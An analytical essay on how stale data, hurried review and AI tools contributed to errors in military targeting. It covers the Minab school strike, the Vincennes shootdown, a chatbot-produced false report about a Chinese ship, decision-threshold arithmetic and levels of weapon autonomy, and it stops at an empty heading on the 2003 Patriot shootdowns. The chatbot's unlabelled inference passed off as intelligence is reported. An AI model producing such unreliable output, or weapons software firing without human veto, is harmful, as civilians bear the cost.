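On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News investigation that found at least 156 people were killed, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Los Angeles Times counts at least 123 children among the dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

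President Trump at one point blamed Iran for the school strike, without evidence. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its full report by October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and their accounts are not fully consistent.

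Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the elite branch of Iran's military, in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The US targeting data was out of date and still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

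The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and commented on them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official database that the US uses to develop targets, and the comment never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database. The article cites an earlier *New York Times* report that the analyst had told one other person the building appeared to be a school.

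The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s, and staff often still enter data by hand. The Los Angeles Times reports that at least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery have historically had no link to it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as having "long-standing deficiencies" and as "unable to meet current needs". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which is responsible for MIDB, has a more automated successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS. Both systems are now in use, but the full move to MARS is years behind schedule and MIDB remains the authoritative source for targeting.

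MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. An officer who checked the Minab target against the no-strike list would therefore have consulted the same database that listed the school as a military site. The check would have added very little, even though it would have seemed independent.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school was entered into Maven under its old classification and became one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to the Los Angeles Times. Preparing lists of proposed targets once took staff hours, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed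 targets, though the rules did not require it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the Pentagon's units that did this work. The team at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, shrank from ten people to one, and no specialist looked at the Minab site.

Another safeguard was target vetting, which US doctrine makes optional. Officials check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and discuss new imagery and any disagreements about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official quoted by the Los Angeles Times said it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the attack on Iran, but any vetting this building received did not correct its label.

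Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab. The officials who described the investigation gave a somewhat different account, saying that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why the staff expected this.

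These accounts are hard to reconcile without the Pentagon's report. The New Arab doesn't name the platform that contained the alerts, so it may not have been Maven. Perhaps the people who developed the targets saw the warnings and dismissed them, while those who worked with the finished list saw none and took that as a good sign. If staff dismissed warnings because they were in a hurry, more warnings would change little, but if the people who approved the targets never saw any, passing the warnings on to them might have saved the school.

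Palantir, the company that makes Maven, denies that its software was to blame. A spokesperson said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence of a fault in the software. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Maven may well have done everything Palantir promised, and staff may still have skipped a check because they thought the software made it. Before a unit uses such a system, its users should read a written list of which checks the software makes and which people must make.

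The procedure above would have set the following entries next to each other:

| | Targeting database | Analyst's tool | Public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Revolutionary Guard naval facility | site has changed | school |
| Age | classification at least ten years old | comment from 2019 | images from 2018 and later |
| Links | supplied the data for target lists | no link to the targeting database | no routine check reported |
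| Correction | nobody changed the entry, despite several reviews | comment went no further | not applicable |

The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated in seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the wall and the play markings had appeared, and could have shown anyone who compared them with the label that it was wrong. Newer images help only if a person or a program checks the label against them.

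Albergotti argues that people rather than AI were at fault. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign told him that the site would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that analysts select in advance, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. People missed the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. On this view, AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. According to Reuters, even Iranian business listings included it.

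Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. Officials directly involved in the investigation later named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, hurried planning and the cuts to civilian-harm staff. They probably had better information, although they too were anonymous and said they could share only part of it.

The two accounts are compatible on the main point. People created the false entry and left it uncorrected for years before Maven processed it. Maven then helped put the building on a list of first-day targets within minutes, and the faster process left fewer chances for anyone to check it again. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review". Whether AI would have caught the error depends on what it was asked to do. Software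 that compared the label with recent images might well have caught it, but a language model summarising MIDB would have repeated that the school was a naval facility.

An out-of-date database may explain an attack, but it doesn't remove the attackers' legal duty to check their targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that under the laws of war an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. United Nations investigators concluded that the US had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

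Afterwards, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't tell how much protection it gives without knowing how many anomalies it caught, how many it missed and how often it raised a false alarm.

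The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April. The Los Angeles Times reports that an updated section tells commands to set guidance on limiting civilian injuries and to consider criteria for positively identifying a target. The document says everyone involved in targeting should share standardised data rather than rely on local databases, but acknowledges that no single system yet connects them.

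### A track number on the USS Vincennes

In Minab, the correct information was held in the wrong data store. A ship's crew can also have accurate, current information but associate it with the wrong object.

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai. The cruiser's crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

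Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and had recorded the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route. Yet crew members had told the captain that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty attributed this largely to stress and to what he called "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect.

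Later accounts offer another explanation. Warships that share radar data give each aircraft a track number. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked it as 4131. The system merged the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was descending far from the scene. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, a crew member who looked up that number would have given him accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

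This would explain why trained people reported a descent when the ship's own recordings showed a climb. But anyone who kept reading the altitude from the airliner's current track should have seen it rise, and a single mistaken lookup would not account for repeated reports of a descent. Fogarty's explanation also has a weakness, since "scenario fulfillment" can explain almost any misreading after the event. Both explanations may be partly right, because a crew that already expected an attack had little reason to question a number that seemed to confirm one.

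The reused number also can't explain why the crew first thought of an F-14. Fogarty's report found a separate mix-up. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code that helps identify them. An operator had aimed the query at the airliner while it was near the airport and did not move the aiming window as it flew away, so he probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

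Both mix-ups belong in the row for identifiers. The practical defence is to give a second detail along with the number. If the captain had asked about "4474, twenty miles to the north-east", the crew member could have noticed that 4474 was somewhere else. Designers can also make a system wait before it reuses a number, though the system may then run short of numbers on a busy day.

### A false report in the right format

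In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent the report out. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials examined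 the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

The story relies on anonymous sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, and two of them mentioned the armed personnel, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the cargo information originated, responded to CNN. CNN couldn't determine what the cargo really was, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government system.

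The chatbot made a wrong inference, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that the manifest itself was wrong. The answer was then formatted as a report, and other people took the inference as data. Decision-makers were used to relying on documents in that format, and they could not tell from this one's appearance that it was different. If the report were entered in the table, its source would correctly be listed as "Special Operations Command", but its provenance would be blank.

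Such a report can also be mistaken for its own confirmation. If somebody stores it in a database, another analyst's chatbot may later retrieve it and repeat the claim, so that a commander appears to have two sources. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting. It is much older than AI, but a chatbot that searches many databases at once and writes fluent summaries makes it easier to do by accident. Anyone counting sources should count the original observations rather than the documents that mention them.

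Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, notes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that people were in the loop throughout and passed the error on. The only exceptions were the officials who finally examined the report and stopped the operation. Their check shows that human review can work if the person looks at the evidence behind a conclusion, but it came very late, and the published accounts don't explain what prompted it.

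### Remedies and what limits them

**Expiry dates.** Each entry in a database can have an expiry date, after which nobody may use the entry for a decision until someone has rechecked it. How long an entry stays valid should depend on what it records. A building's location rarely changes, but its use can change within a year, and a truck's position may be useless after ten minutes.

The main difficulty with making every entry expire annually is the amount of work. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence staff began to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical information alone took more than a year, the Los Angeles Times reports. In the mid-2010s, some data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to catch up. Annual expiry would require a similar effort for each country on the list every year. Under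 such pressure, people may renew entries without checking them, and the database would then show a recent date next to an old mistake. Reviewers opened the Minab building's file several times without correcting it.

An expiry date can also either trigger a warning or block use of the entry. CNN's sources say officials in a hurry ignored warnings. A block is harder to ignore, but it could stop a unit under fire from using an entry that is a week past its date but still correct. A reasonable compromise would let a named officer lift the block by giving a reason, which the system records. Deciding what the machine may do without approval includes considering how much time that officer needs.

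A provenance tag that stays with each piece of data can show who observed it, when, and which people or programs have processed it since. Thorne argues that AI output should be clearly labeled, and that people should test it against independent sources before anyone acts on it. In the ship's case, a tag reading "a chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no analyst has confirmed it" might have prompted the closer look before the aircraft took off.

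Tags get lost when someone copies text into a new document, as the analyst did. They can also be removed for secrecy, because a tag that names an informant may be more sensitive than the report itself. A plain "AI-assisted" label will soon mean little, because the Pentagon plans to make AI tools available to about 3 million military and civilian staff, and most documents may eventually carry one. A useful tag has to distinguish a program that corrected the spelling from one that determined what was in the hold. Readers would also need common rules for what to do when they see a tag, and officials told CNN that no single standard exists for checking information produced by AI.

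Linking the data stores addresses the reported failure at Minab more directly than the other remedies do. If the analyst's tool had passed its comments to MIDB, the 2019 remark could have appeared next to the building's label. However, the delays to MARS show that linking data stores is slow.

Linking data stores spreads errors as readily as corrections. If every store accepts updates from every other, a false report about a ship's cargo can reach all of them in seconds, and an enemy who gets into one can corrupt the rest. Links also depend on shared identifiers, because software can't attach a comment to the right building if one system records coordinates and the other records a name. When two linked stores have conflicting entries, the newer one may be wrong. A safe rule is to show both entries, prevent the software from choosing between them, and send the conflict to someone with the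 authority to correct the database. That person will need enough time and staff, or the conflicts will pile up as the analysts' comments did.

Software can automatically compare each target with other sources and flag contradictions for a person to examine. Some targeting experts suggest checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps, and the function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike works similarly. These checks are fast enough for a list of a thousand targets, which no human team could research in a day.

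Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have a wrong label, and the check catches 80 percent of the wrong labels but also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. Staff would have to investigate about 58 flags, roughly 50 of them false, to find 8 errors. The other 2 mislabelled targets would stay on the list unflagged. If most flags turn out to be false alarms, staff may begin to dismiss them.

A cross-check is only as reliable as its sources. Public maps cover some countries poorly, an enemy can mark a barracks as a school, and a check that draws on MIDB will repeat MIDB's mistakes. People may also treat the absence of a flag as approval, as some Centcom staff apparently did with a check that Maven may never have made. The software should therefore list the checks it ran on each target and the date of each source. An officer could then see whether an unflagged building had been compared with last week's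 satellite image or only with its own entry in the database.

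## Working out when different data will lead to different decisions

A comparison of data can turn up dozens of differences, but most won't change anyone's decision. A difference matters only if it can move one side's estimate past the threshold at which that side would act. A few numbers are enough to work out how large the difference has to be.

### The decision threshold

Suppose an officer on a warship and an AI-based warning system can each raise an alert about an unidentified aircraft. An alert sends the crew to their stations and may force an airliner to turn away. A correct decision costs nothing, a false alarm costs 3, and missing a hostile aircraft costs 7. If p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the expected costs are:

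- raising the alert: (1 − p) × C_false alarm
- staying silent: p × C_miss

The alert is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

With costs of 3 and 7, the threshold is 3/10, or 30 percent. Costs of 30 and 70 give the same threshold, because only their ratio matters. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent rule for radiologists deciding whether a patient has a disease.

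The threshold applies to only one action. Shooting down an airliner is far worse than sending a crew to its stations for nothing, so the threshold for firing a missile should be much higher than 30 percent.

### One aircraft and two sets of data

Suppose 5 percent of unidentified aircraft are hostile and the rest are civil. This figure is the prior, the probability that an aircraft is hostile before anyone looks at data about it. The machine has radar data showing that one of these aircraft is flying fast and straight towards the ship. A hostile aircraft is 20 times more likely than a civil one to fly such a track.

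Out of 1,000 unidentified aircraft, 50 would be hostile and 950 civil. If 80 percent of the hostile aircraft and 4 percent of the civil ones fly such a track, the machine will detect 40 hostile and 38 civil aircraft flying one. The probability that this one is hostile is therefore 40/78, or 51 percent, and the machine raises the alert.

The officer has no track data, only a flight schedule, which shows an airliner due at this place and time. A match with the schedule is 25 times more likely if the aircraft is civil. If half of the 950 civil aircraft and 2 percent of the 50 hostile ones match, there will be 475 civil matches and one hostile match. She therefore estimates a 0.2 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile, and stays silent.

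Odds make it easier to combine the two pieces of evidence. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 20 for the track and dividing by 25 for the schedule gives 20 to 475, or a probability of about 4 percent. Neither the officer nor the machine should raise the alert if they have all the data.

| Data used | Odds that the aircraft is hostile | Probability | Decision at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
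| Prior only | 1 to 19 | 5% | no alert |
| Track | 20 to 19 | 51% | alert |
| Schedule | 1 to 475 | 0.2% | no alert |
| Track and schedule | 20 to 475 | 4% | no alert |

The same arithmetic shows that if there is time to send only one item, it should be the schedule. The schedule can change the machine's decision, because evidence only about 2.5 times as likely from a civil aircraft as from a hostile one would bring the machine's 51 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile below the threshold. The track can't change the officer's decision, because the officer's 0.2 percent would pass the threshold only with evidence about 200 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a civil one.

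Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the track and the schedule are independent once it is known whether the aircraft is hostile. An attacker who deliberately follows an airliner's timetable breaks that assumption, and a match with the schedule is then much weaker evidence that the aircraft is not hostile.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Circular reporting can badly distort these numbers. Suppose an allied headquarters repeats the machine's finding in a summary, and the machine counts the summary as new evidence, as strong as the original finding. It multiplies the odds by 20 again, which gives 400 to 19, and its estimate rises from 51 to 95 percent although nobody has observed anything new.

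Double counting can also undo the benefit of sharing data. If the team adds the flight schedule but counts the track twice, the odds are 400 to 475, a probability of 46 percent. The team will then raise an alert, even though counting the track once would give a probability of 4 percent, which is too low to justify one.

Engineers who combine reports from many sensors, a field called data fusion, have two main defences against counting the same evidence twice. One is provenance tracking, in which each observation carries an identifier and the system uses each identifier only once. The other is to record what the system has sent to others and divide that out of what comes back. If the returning report would multiply the odds by 20, and the machine's own contribution was also a factor of 20, dividing one by the other gives 1 and the odds stay the same.

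The other defence, covariance intersection, is meant for cases in which the identifiers are missing and nobody knows how much two reports overlap. It applies to estimates such as an aircraft's position. Each estimate comes with a covariance, which describes how large its errors are likely to be and in which directions. For estimates a and b with covariances A and B, the combined estimate c and its covariance C are:

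C⁻¹ = w × A⁻¹ + (1 − w) × B⁻¹

c = C × (w × A⁻¹ × a + (1 − w) × B⁻¹ × b)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually choose it to minimize the combined uncertainty. The ordinary formula for independent estimates counts both in full, but here the weights add up to one, so a repeated report can't make the result look more certain than it is.

For example, two reports may each give the aircraft's position with a typical error of 100 metres. Combining them as if they were independent gives an estimated error of about 71 metres, while covariance intersection gives 100. The larger figure is correct if both reports came from the same radar, but if they came from separate radars, covariance intersection has ignored useful information. It can still improve the estimate when one radar measures distance well and the other measures direction well. A similar rule for probabilities would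 combine two reports of 51 percent into an estimate of 51 percent.

### Agreeing without sharing the data

Sometimes one side can't share its data. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mentions legal limits, lack of bandwidth, and observations that a model can't use, such as a doctor's impression of a patient's mood. In these cases, the two sides might exchange only their conclusions.

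*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the agreement theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which concerns two people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability and start from the same correct prior. If they have common knowledge of each other's estimates, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different data. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

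Later work showed how people can reach this point by talking. In the aircraft example, the officer hears "51 percent" and knows that the machine started from 5 percent, so she can work out that its evidence favours a hostile aircraft by 20 to 1. She multiplies her own odds by 20, gets 4 percent and reports that figure. The machine can do the same calculation in reverse. They agree after two messages without revealing the track or the schedule. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such exchanges end in agreement after a finite number of rounds if there are finitely many possible situations.

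The agreed answer can still be worse than the one they would reach by sharing their data. Suppose a friendly aircraft sends a code with two matching halves, and a hostile one sends halves that don't match. The machine receives one half and the officer the other. Neither can learn anything from one half alone, so both put the chance that the aircraft is hostile at 50 percent and agree at once, even though they would know for certain if they compared the halves. This example is adapted from Collina and colleagues, whose 2025 paper gives conditions under which exchanging estimates gives the benefit of combining the data. Roughly, whenever the combined data would help, at least one side's data must help a little by itself.

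Aumann's theorem requires perfect reasoners, which neither people nor AI models are. The 2024 protocols of Collina and colleagues replace this requirement with a weaker one called conversation calibration. The machine and the person take turns giving estimates until their estimates are close enough. If the officer says 20 percent and the machine then answers 70 percent, the aircraft should turn out to be hostile in 70 percent of such cases. The same must hold for every other pair of answers and for the officer's replies. An algorithm can make any model satisfy this condition, but nothing guarantees that a person will.

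If both sides satisfy this condition over a long series of cases, their estimates come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of the cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final estimates are also more accurate than their initial ones. To come within 10 percentage points in 90 percent of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds. Most conversations might be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. In another version, the two sides exchange only the actions they prefer, and the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds with the same values. In that version, ε measures how much worse one side expects the other's action to be.

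However, exchanging only actions can lose information. An officer who hears "alert" can't tell whether the machine's estimate is 31 or 99 percent. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a simple model in which two agents hold three pieces of evidence between them. When the agents exchange only their preferred actions, they fail to settle on the best choice given all the evidence a quarter of the time. When they exchange exact probabilities, they use all the evidence.

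In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) object that agreement protocols treat the person and the AI system as equals, although only the person is accountable for the decision. They instead have the person and the machine each propose a shortlist of possible answers. The machine should rarely drop a correct answer that is on the person's list, and should usually add the correct answer if the person has missed it. Users decide how often the machine may fail at each of these tasks, and the person and the machine never have to agree. The method kept failures at the chosen rates with simulated users in medical diagnosis and with real people in a picture-reasoning task.

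### Why the conditions often fail in military use

Armed forces can rarely count on a common prior. A warning system trained on peacetime traffic may start from 5 percent, while an officer who has just read a warning of an attack may start from 40 percent. Given both the track and the schedule, the officer's estimate is 35 percent and she raises the alert, while the machine's is 4 percent. The crew of the *Vincennes* had been fighting gunboats that morning and probably had a high prior too. If each side receives only the other's final estimate and doesn't know its prior, it will also misjudge the other's evidence.

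Secrecy can cause double counting by hiding where a judgement came from. An intelligence officer may be allowed to tell a ship's crew "probably hostile" but not that the judgement comes from the ship's own radar track, so the crew may count the track twice. Secrecy can also prevent common knowledge, because an officer may be unable to reveal that she has an estimate at all.

Time is also short. A jet flying at 900 kilometres per hour covers 75 kilometres in five minutes. An officer might manage two or three exchanges with the machine in that time, and she has other tasks to do.

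Many models also can't state reliable probabilities. Shi and colleagues had pairs of AI agents solve mazes in which each agent could see only half of the map. With three of the four language models tested, agents that sent their partner stated probabilities did no better than agents that sent their preferred move. The researchers then trained a small program to correct the probabilities, using mazes with known answers, and average success at least doubled after four rounds. But for one model, much of the gain came from learning that two of the four possible moves were rarely correct. The experiments involved no people. The researchers also note that more capable models seem to state their uncertainty better.

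This kind of correction needs many past cases in which someone learned the truth. The protocols of Collina and colleagues and the method of Noorani and colleagues also assume that the answer is known after each case. In military operations, it often remains unknown. An unidentified aircraft that turns away may have been an attacker or a lost airliner. If the ship's crew never finds out which, nobody can use the case to check whether events given a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time.

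### Experiments with unequal information

People often combine their own information with a machine's badly even when they have plenty of time. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the condition, the radiologists saw:

- only the X-ray
- the X-ray and the AI system's probabilities for various diseases
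- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history
- all three

The AI system had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

The AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the system was very confident and reduced it when the system was uncertain. They also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate and those who were confident less accurate. Seeing the clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the system lacked.

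Perfect reasoners would never do worse with additional information. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together explained the results best. The radiologists gave the AI system's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement, even though both were based on the same X-ray. If a radiologist sees a shadow on the lung and the AI system reports a high probability because of the same shadow, she counts the same evidence twice. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, while ignoring the overlap can make some diagnoses worse. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore increase the double counting.

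The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone. In simulations, *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) similarly found that the more a person's and a machine's data overlapped, the more there was to gain from dividing the cases between them and the less from combining their judgements on each case. People and AI systems often seem to combine their judgements poorly, since *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that human-AI teams do worse, on average, than the better partner alone.

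Other experiments gave people some of the information the machine used. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to act as the commander of a spacecraft and decide whether to land a probe on Mars. An AI system considered satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. Some participants never saw these conditions, some saw them, and others saw them and answered questions about them. Everyone saw charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, learned what the AI system recommended and then made a final decision. Each of the two experiments had 90 participants, who did 10 landings each.

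In the first experiment, the AI system was always right. Before participants saw its recommendation, the decisions of those without the information matched it about 60 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 80 to 95 percent for those with the information. Afterwards, average agreement was around 90 percent in every group, because participants without the information had caught up by following the system.

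That habit became a problem in the second experiment, where the AI system was right only 60 percent of the time and failed in certain weather. People who had seen the conditions followed its wrong recommendations significantly less often, but they still followed roughly 40 percent of them. The information also made the task more demanding, and these volunteers had no time limit, so a crew in a hurry might benefit less from it.

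The first experiment also shows that agreement can be a misleading measure of success. A team may agree 90 percent of the time because its members share an understanding of the situation or because one is copying the other. An evaluator can tell which only by recording what people decide before they see the machine's answer.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When the officer and the machine recommend different actions, they should exchange data before they discuss anything else. Otherwise the team may mistake a difference in data for a difference in objectives. The team should trace each item to its original observation, remove duplicates, and have both sides recalculate. If they now choose the same action, the difference in data caused the disagreement.

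If teammates can't share the data, they can share the strength of the evidence and a code for the original observation. For example, the message "Observation 17, 20 to 1 for hostile" doesn't describe the radar. Unlike a final estimate of 51 percent, it also leaves out the sender's prior, so the receiver can combine the evidence with a different prior.

If the disagreement remains, the team should compare thresholds, which are how likely a hostile aircraft would have to be before each side raised the alert. If the thresholds are the same, the team should compare how many of 100 unidentified aircraft each side would have expected to be hostile before it saw any data. Any remaining difference lies in the inference, or how much weight each side gives each piece of evidence.

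In each row of the table below, the officer and the machine both have the track and the schedule. The officer uses the figures from the original example, and the machine differs from the officer in one respect.

| What differs in the machine | Officer's estimate and threshold | Machine's estimate and threshold | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: it treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm | 4%, 30% | 4%, 2% | whoever approved the costs |
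| Prior: it starts from 40% | 4%, 30% | 35%, 30% | someone with recent counts of air traffic |
| Inference: it treats a schedule match as only twice as likely for a civil aircraft | 4%, 30% | 34%, 30% | analysts who can check past flights |

In all three rows the machine raises the alert and the officer doesn't. Small differences can also add up. A machine that started from 20 percent and treated a schedule match as 10 times more likely for a civil aircraft would reach 33 percent and raise the alert, although neither difference would be enough alone.

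A language model may have no explicit threshold or prior that testers can look up, so they have to estimate both in advance by changing one detail of a case at a time until the recommendation changes. A crew can also agree on its own thresholds and priors before a mission, which leaves only the data to exchange while the aircraft is approaching.

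## Deciding what the machine may do without asking

Exchanging data takes time, and an officer may be busy or lose her radio link before she and the machine have finished. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the machine may do when nobody answers.

### From advice to independent action

Suppose a field hospital has a gun that can shoot down small drones. The gun's software detects an approaching object and classifies it as an enemy drone. The officer on duty knows that a friendly drone is due to deliver blood, but nobody has entered the delivery in the software. Her commander can choose among four arrangements.

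| Arrangement | What the software does | If the officer does nothing | When her knowledge can still stop the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | suggests firing | the gun stays silent | when she reads the suggestion, when she aims, and when she fires |
| Action after approval | aims the gun and requests permission | the gun stays silent | when she reads the request |
| Action unless vetoed | announces that it will fire in ten seconds | the gun fires | during those ten seconds, if she is watching |
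| Independent action within limits | fires and reports afterwards | the gun fires | only when someone sets the limits |

If the software only advises, the officer has to find the object in the sky herself, which gives her a chance to remember the delivery. If it asks for approval, she only has to give one answer, and she may base it entirely on what the screen shows. If it acts unless she vetoes, it treats her silence as agreement, even when she is busy bandaging a patient. If it acts independently, she may learn of the mistake only when the blood fails to arrive.

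If each check catches half of the mismatches that reach it, one mismatch in eight gets past three checks, compared with half for a single check. This assumes the checks are independent, and three people who consult the same outdated database provide little more than one check.

Giving a machine more autonomy can prevent some human errors. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the combat system recorded an airliner climbing while the crew reported it descending. But more autonomy also makes the team depend on the machine already having the relevant data.

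Military writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026), these are not agreed legal categories, and the real degree of control depends on whether an operator can step in before the weapon strikes. One machine can also have different arrangements for different tasks. For example, it may be free to choose its flight path but not to fire. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave general tactical instructions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, whose software determined how to carry them out.

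### Limits on a permission

A commander who lets the gun fire by itself can restrict when and at what it does so.

| Limit | Example | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | only within two kilometres of the hospital | people can understand it easily and keep friendly aircraft out | it depends on navigation, which an enemy can deceive, and civilians may enter the area |
| Time | only at night, when no deliveries fly | it fits a schedule that people already know | a delayed delivery may arrive at night |
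| Type of object | only small drones, never aircraft with crews | it keeps the software to objects on which testers have tried it | it depends on correct classification, and both sides may fly the same model |
| Expiry of permission | permission ends after six hours unless an officer renews it | someone has to check whether the facts still hold | renewal can become routine, and permission may run out during an attack |
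| Lost link | the gun stops firing if it loses contact with the officer | the gun never fires when nobody can veto it | an enemy can disable the gun by jamming the radio |

The hardest rule to choose is what a drone should do when it loses contact, because the enemy can often decide when that happens by jamming the link. The drone can return home, circle and wait, continue to the target a person chose, or look for a new one. If it returns home, jamming alone is enough to stop the attack, but if it continues, nobody can call it off when a school bus pulls up beside the target. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons allowed semi-autonomous drones that lost contact to continue to targets an operator had already selected, but not to choose new ones.

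Limits also depend on the data available to the person who sets them. If the blood delivery is late, the friendly drone can arrive at night, within two kilometres of the hospital, and look exactly like the type the gun may shoot. The gun could then shoot it without breaking any limit in the table. What the officer knows about deliveries would have protected the drone only if the person who set the limits had asked her first.

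### How much time a reviewer has

Human approval needs time as well as authority. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 proposed targets to review in 24 hours. One reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds per target, and ten reviewers dividing the work would have about 14 minutes. These figures don't describe any actual campaign, since staff can review many targets weeks before an attack begins.

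The ten reviewers would also need to sleep, and if each works a 12-hour shift, the time per target falls to about 7 minutes. If two people must also review every target separately, it falls to 3.6 minutes, which may be enough to read a summary but is hardly enough to trace a label back to its original photograph.

A headquarters could concentrate on the riskiest targets. Spending 30 minutes on each of 100 targets and one minute on each of the other 900 takes 65 hours, which six people could cover in one 12-hour shift. But someone must first identify the 100 riskiest, and a school that the database lists as a naval facility, as at Minab, may look routine.

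### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

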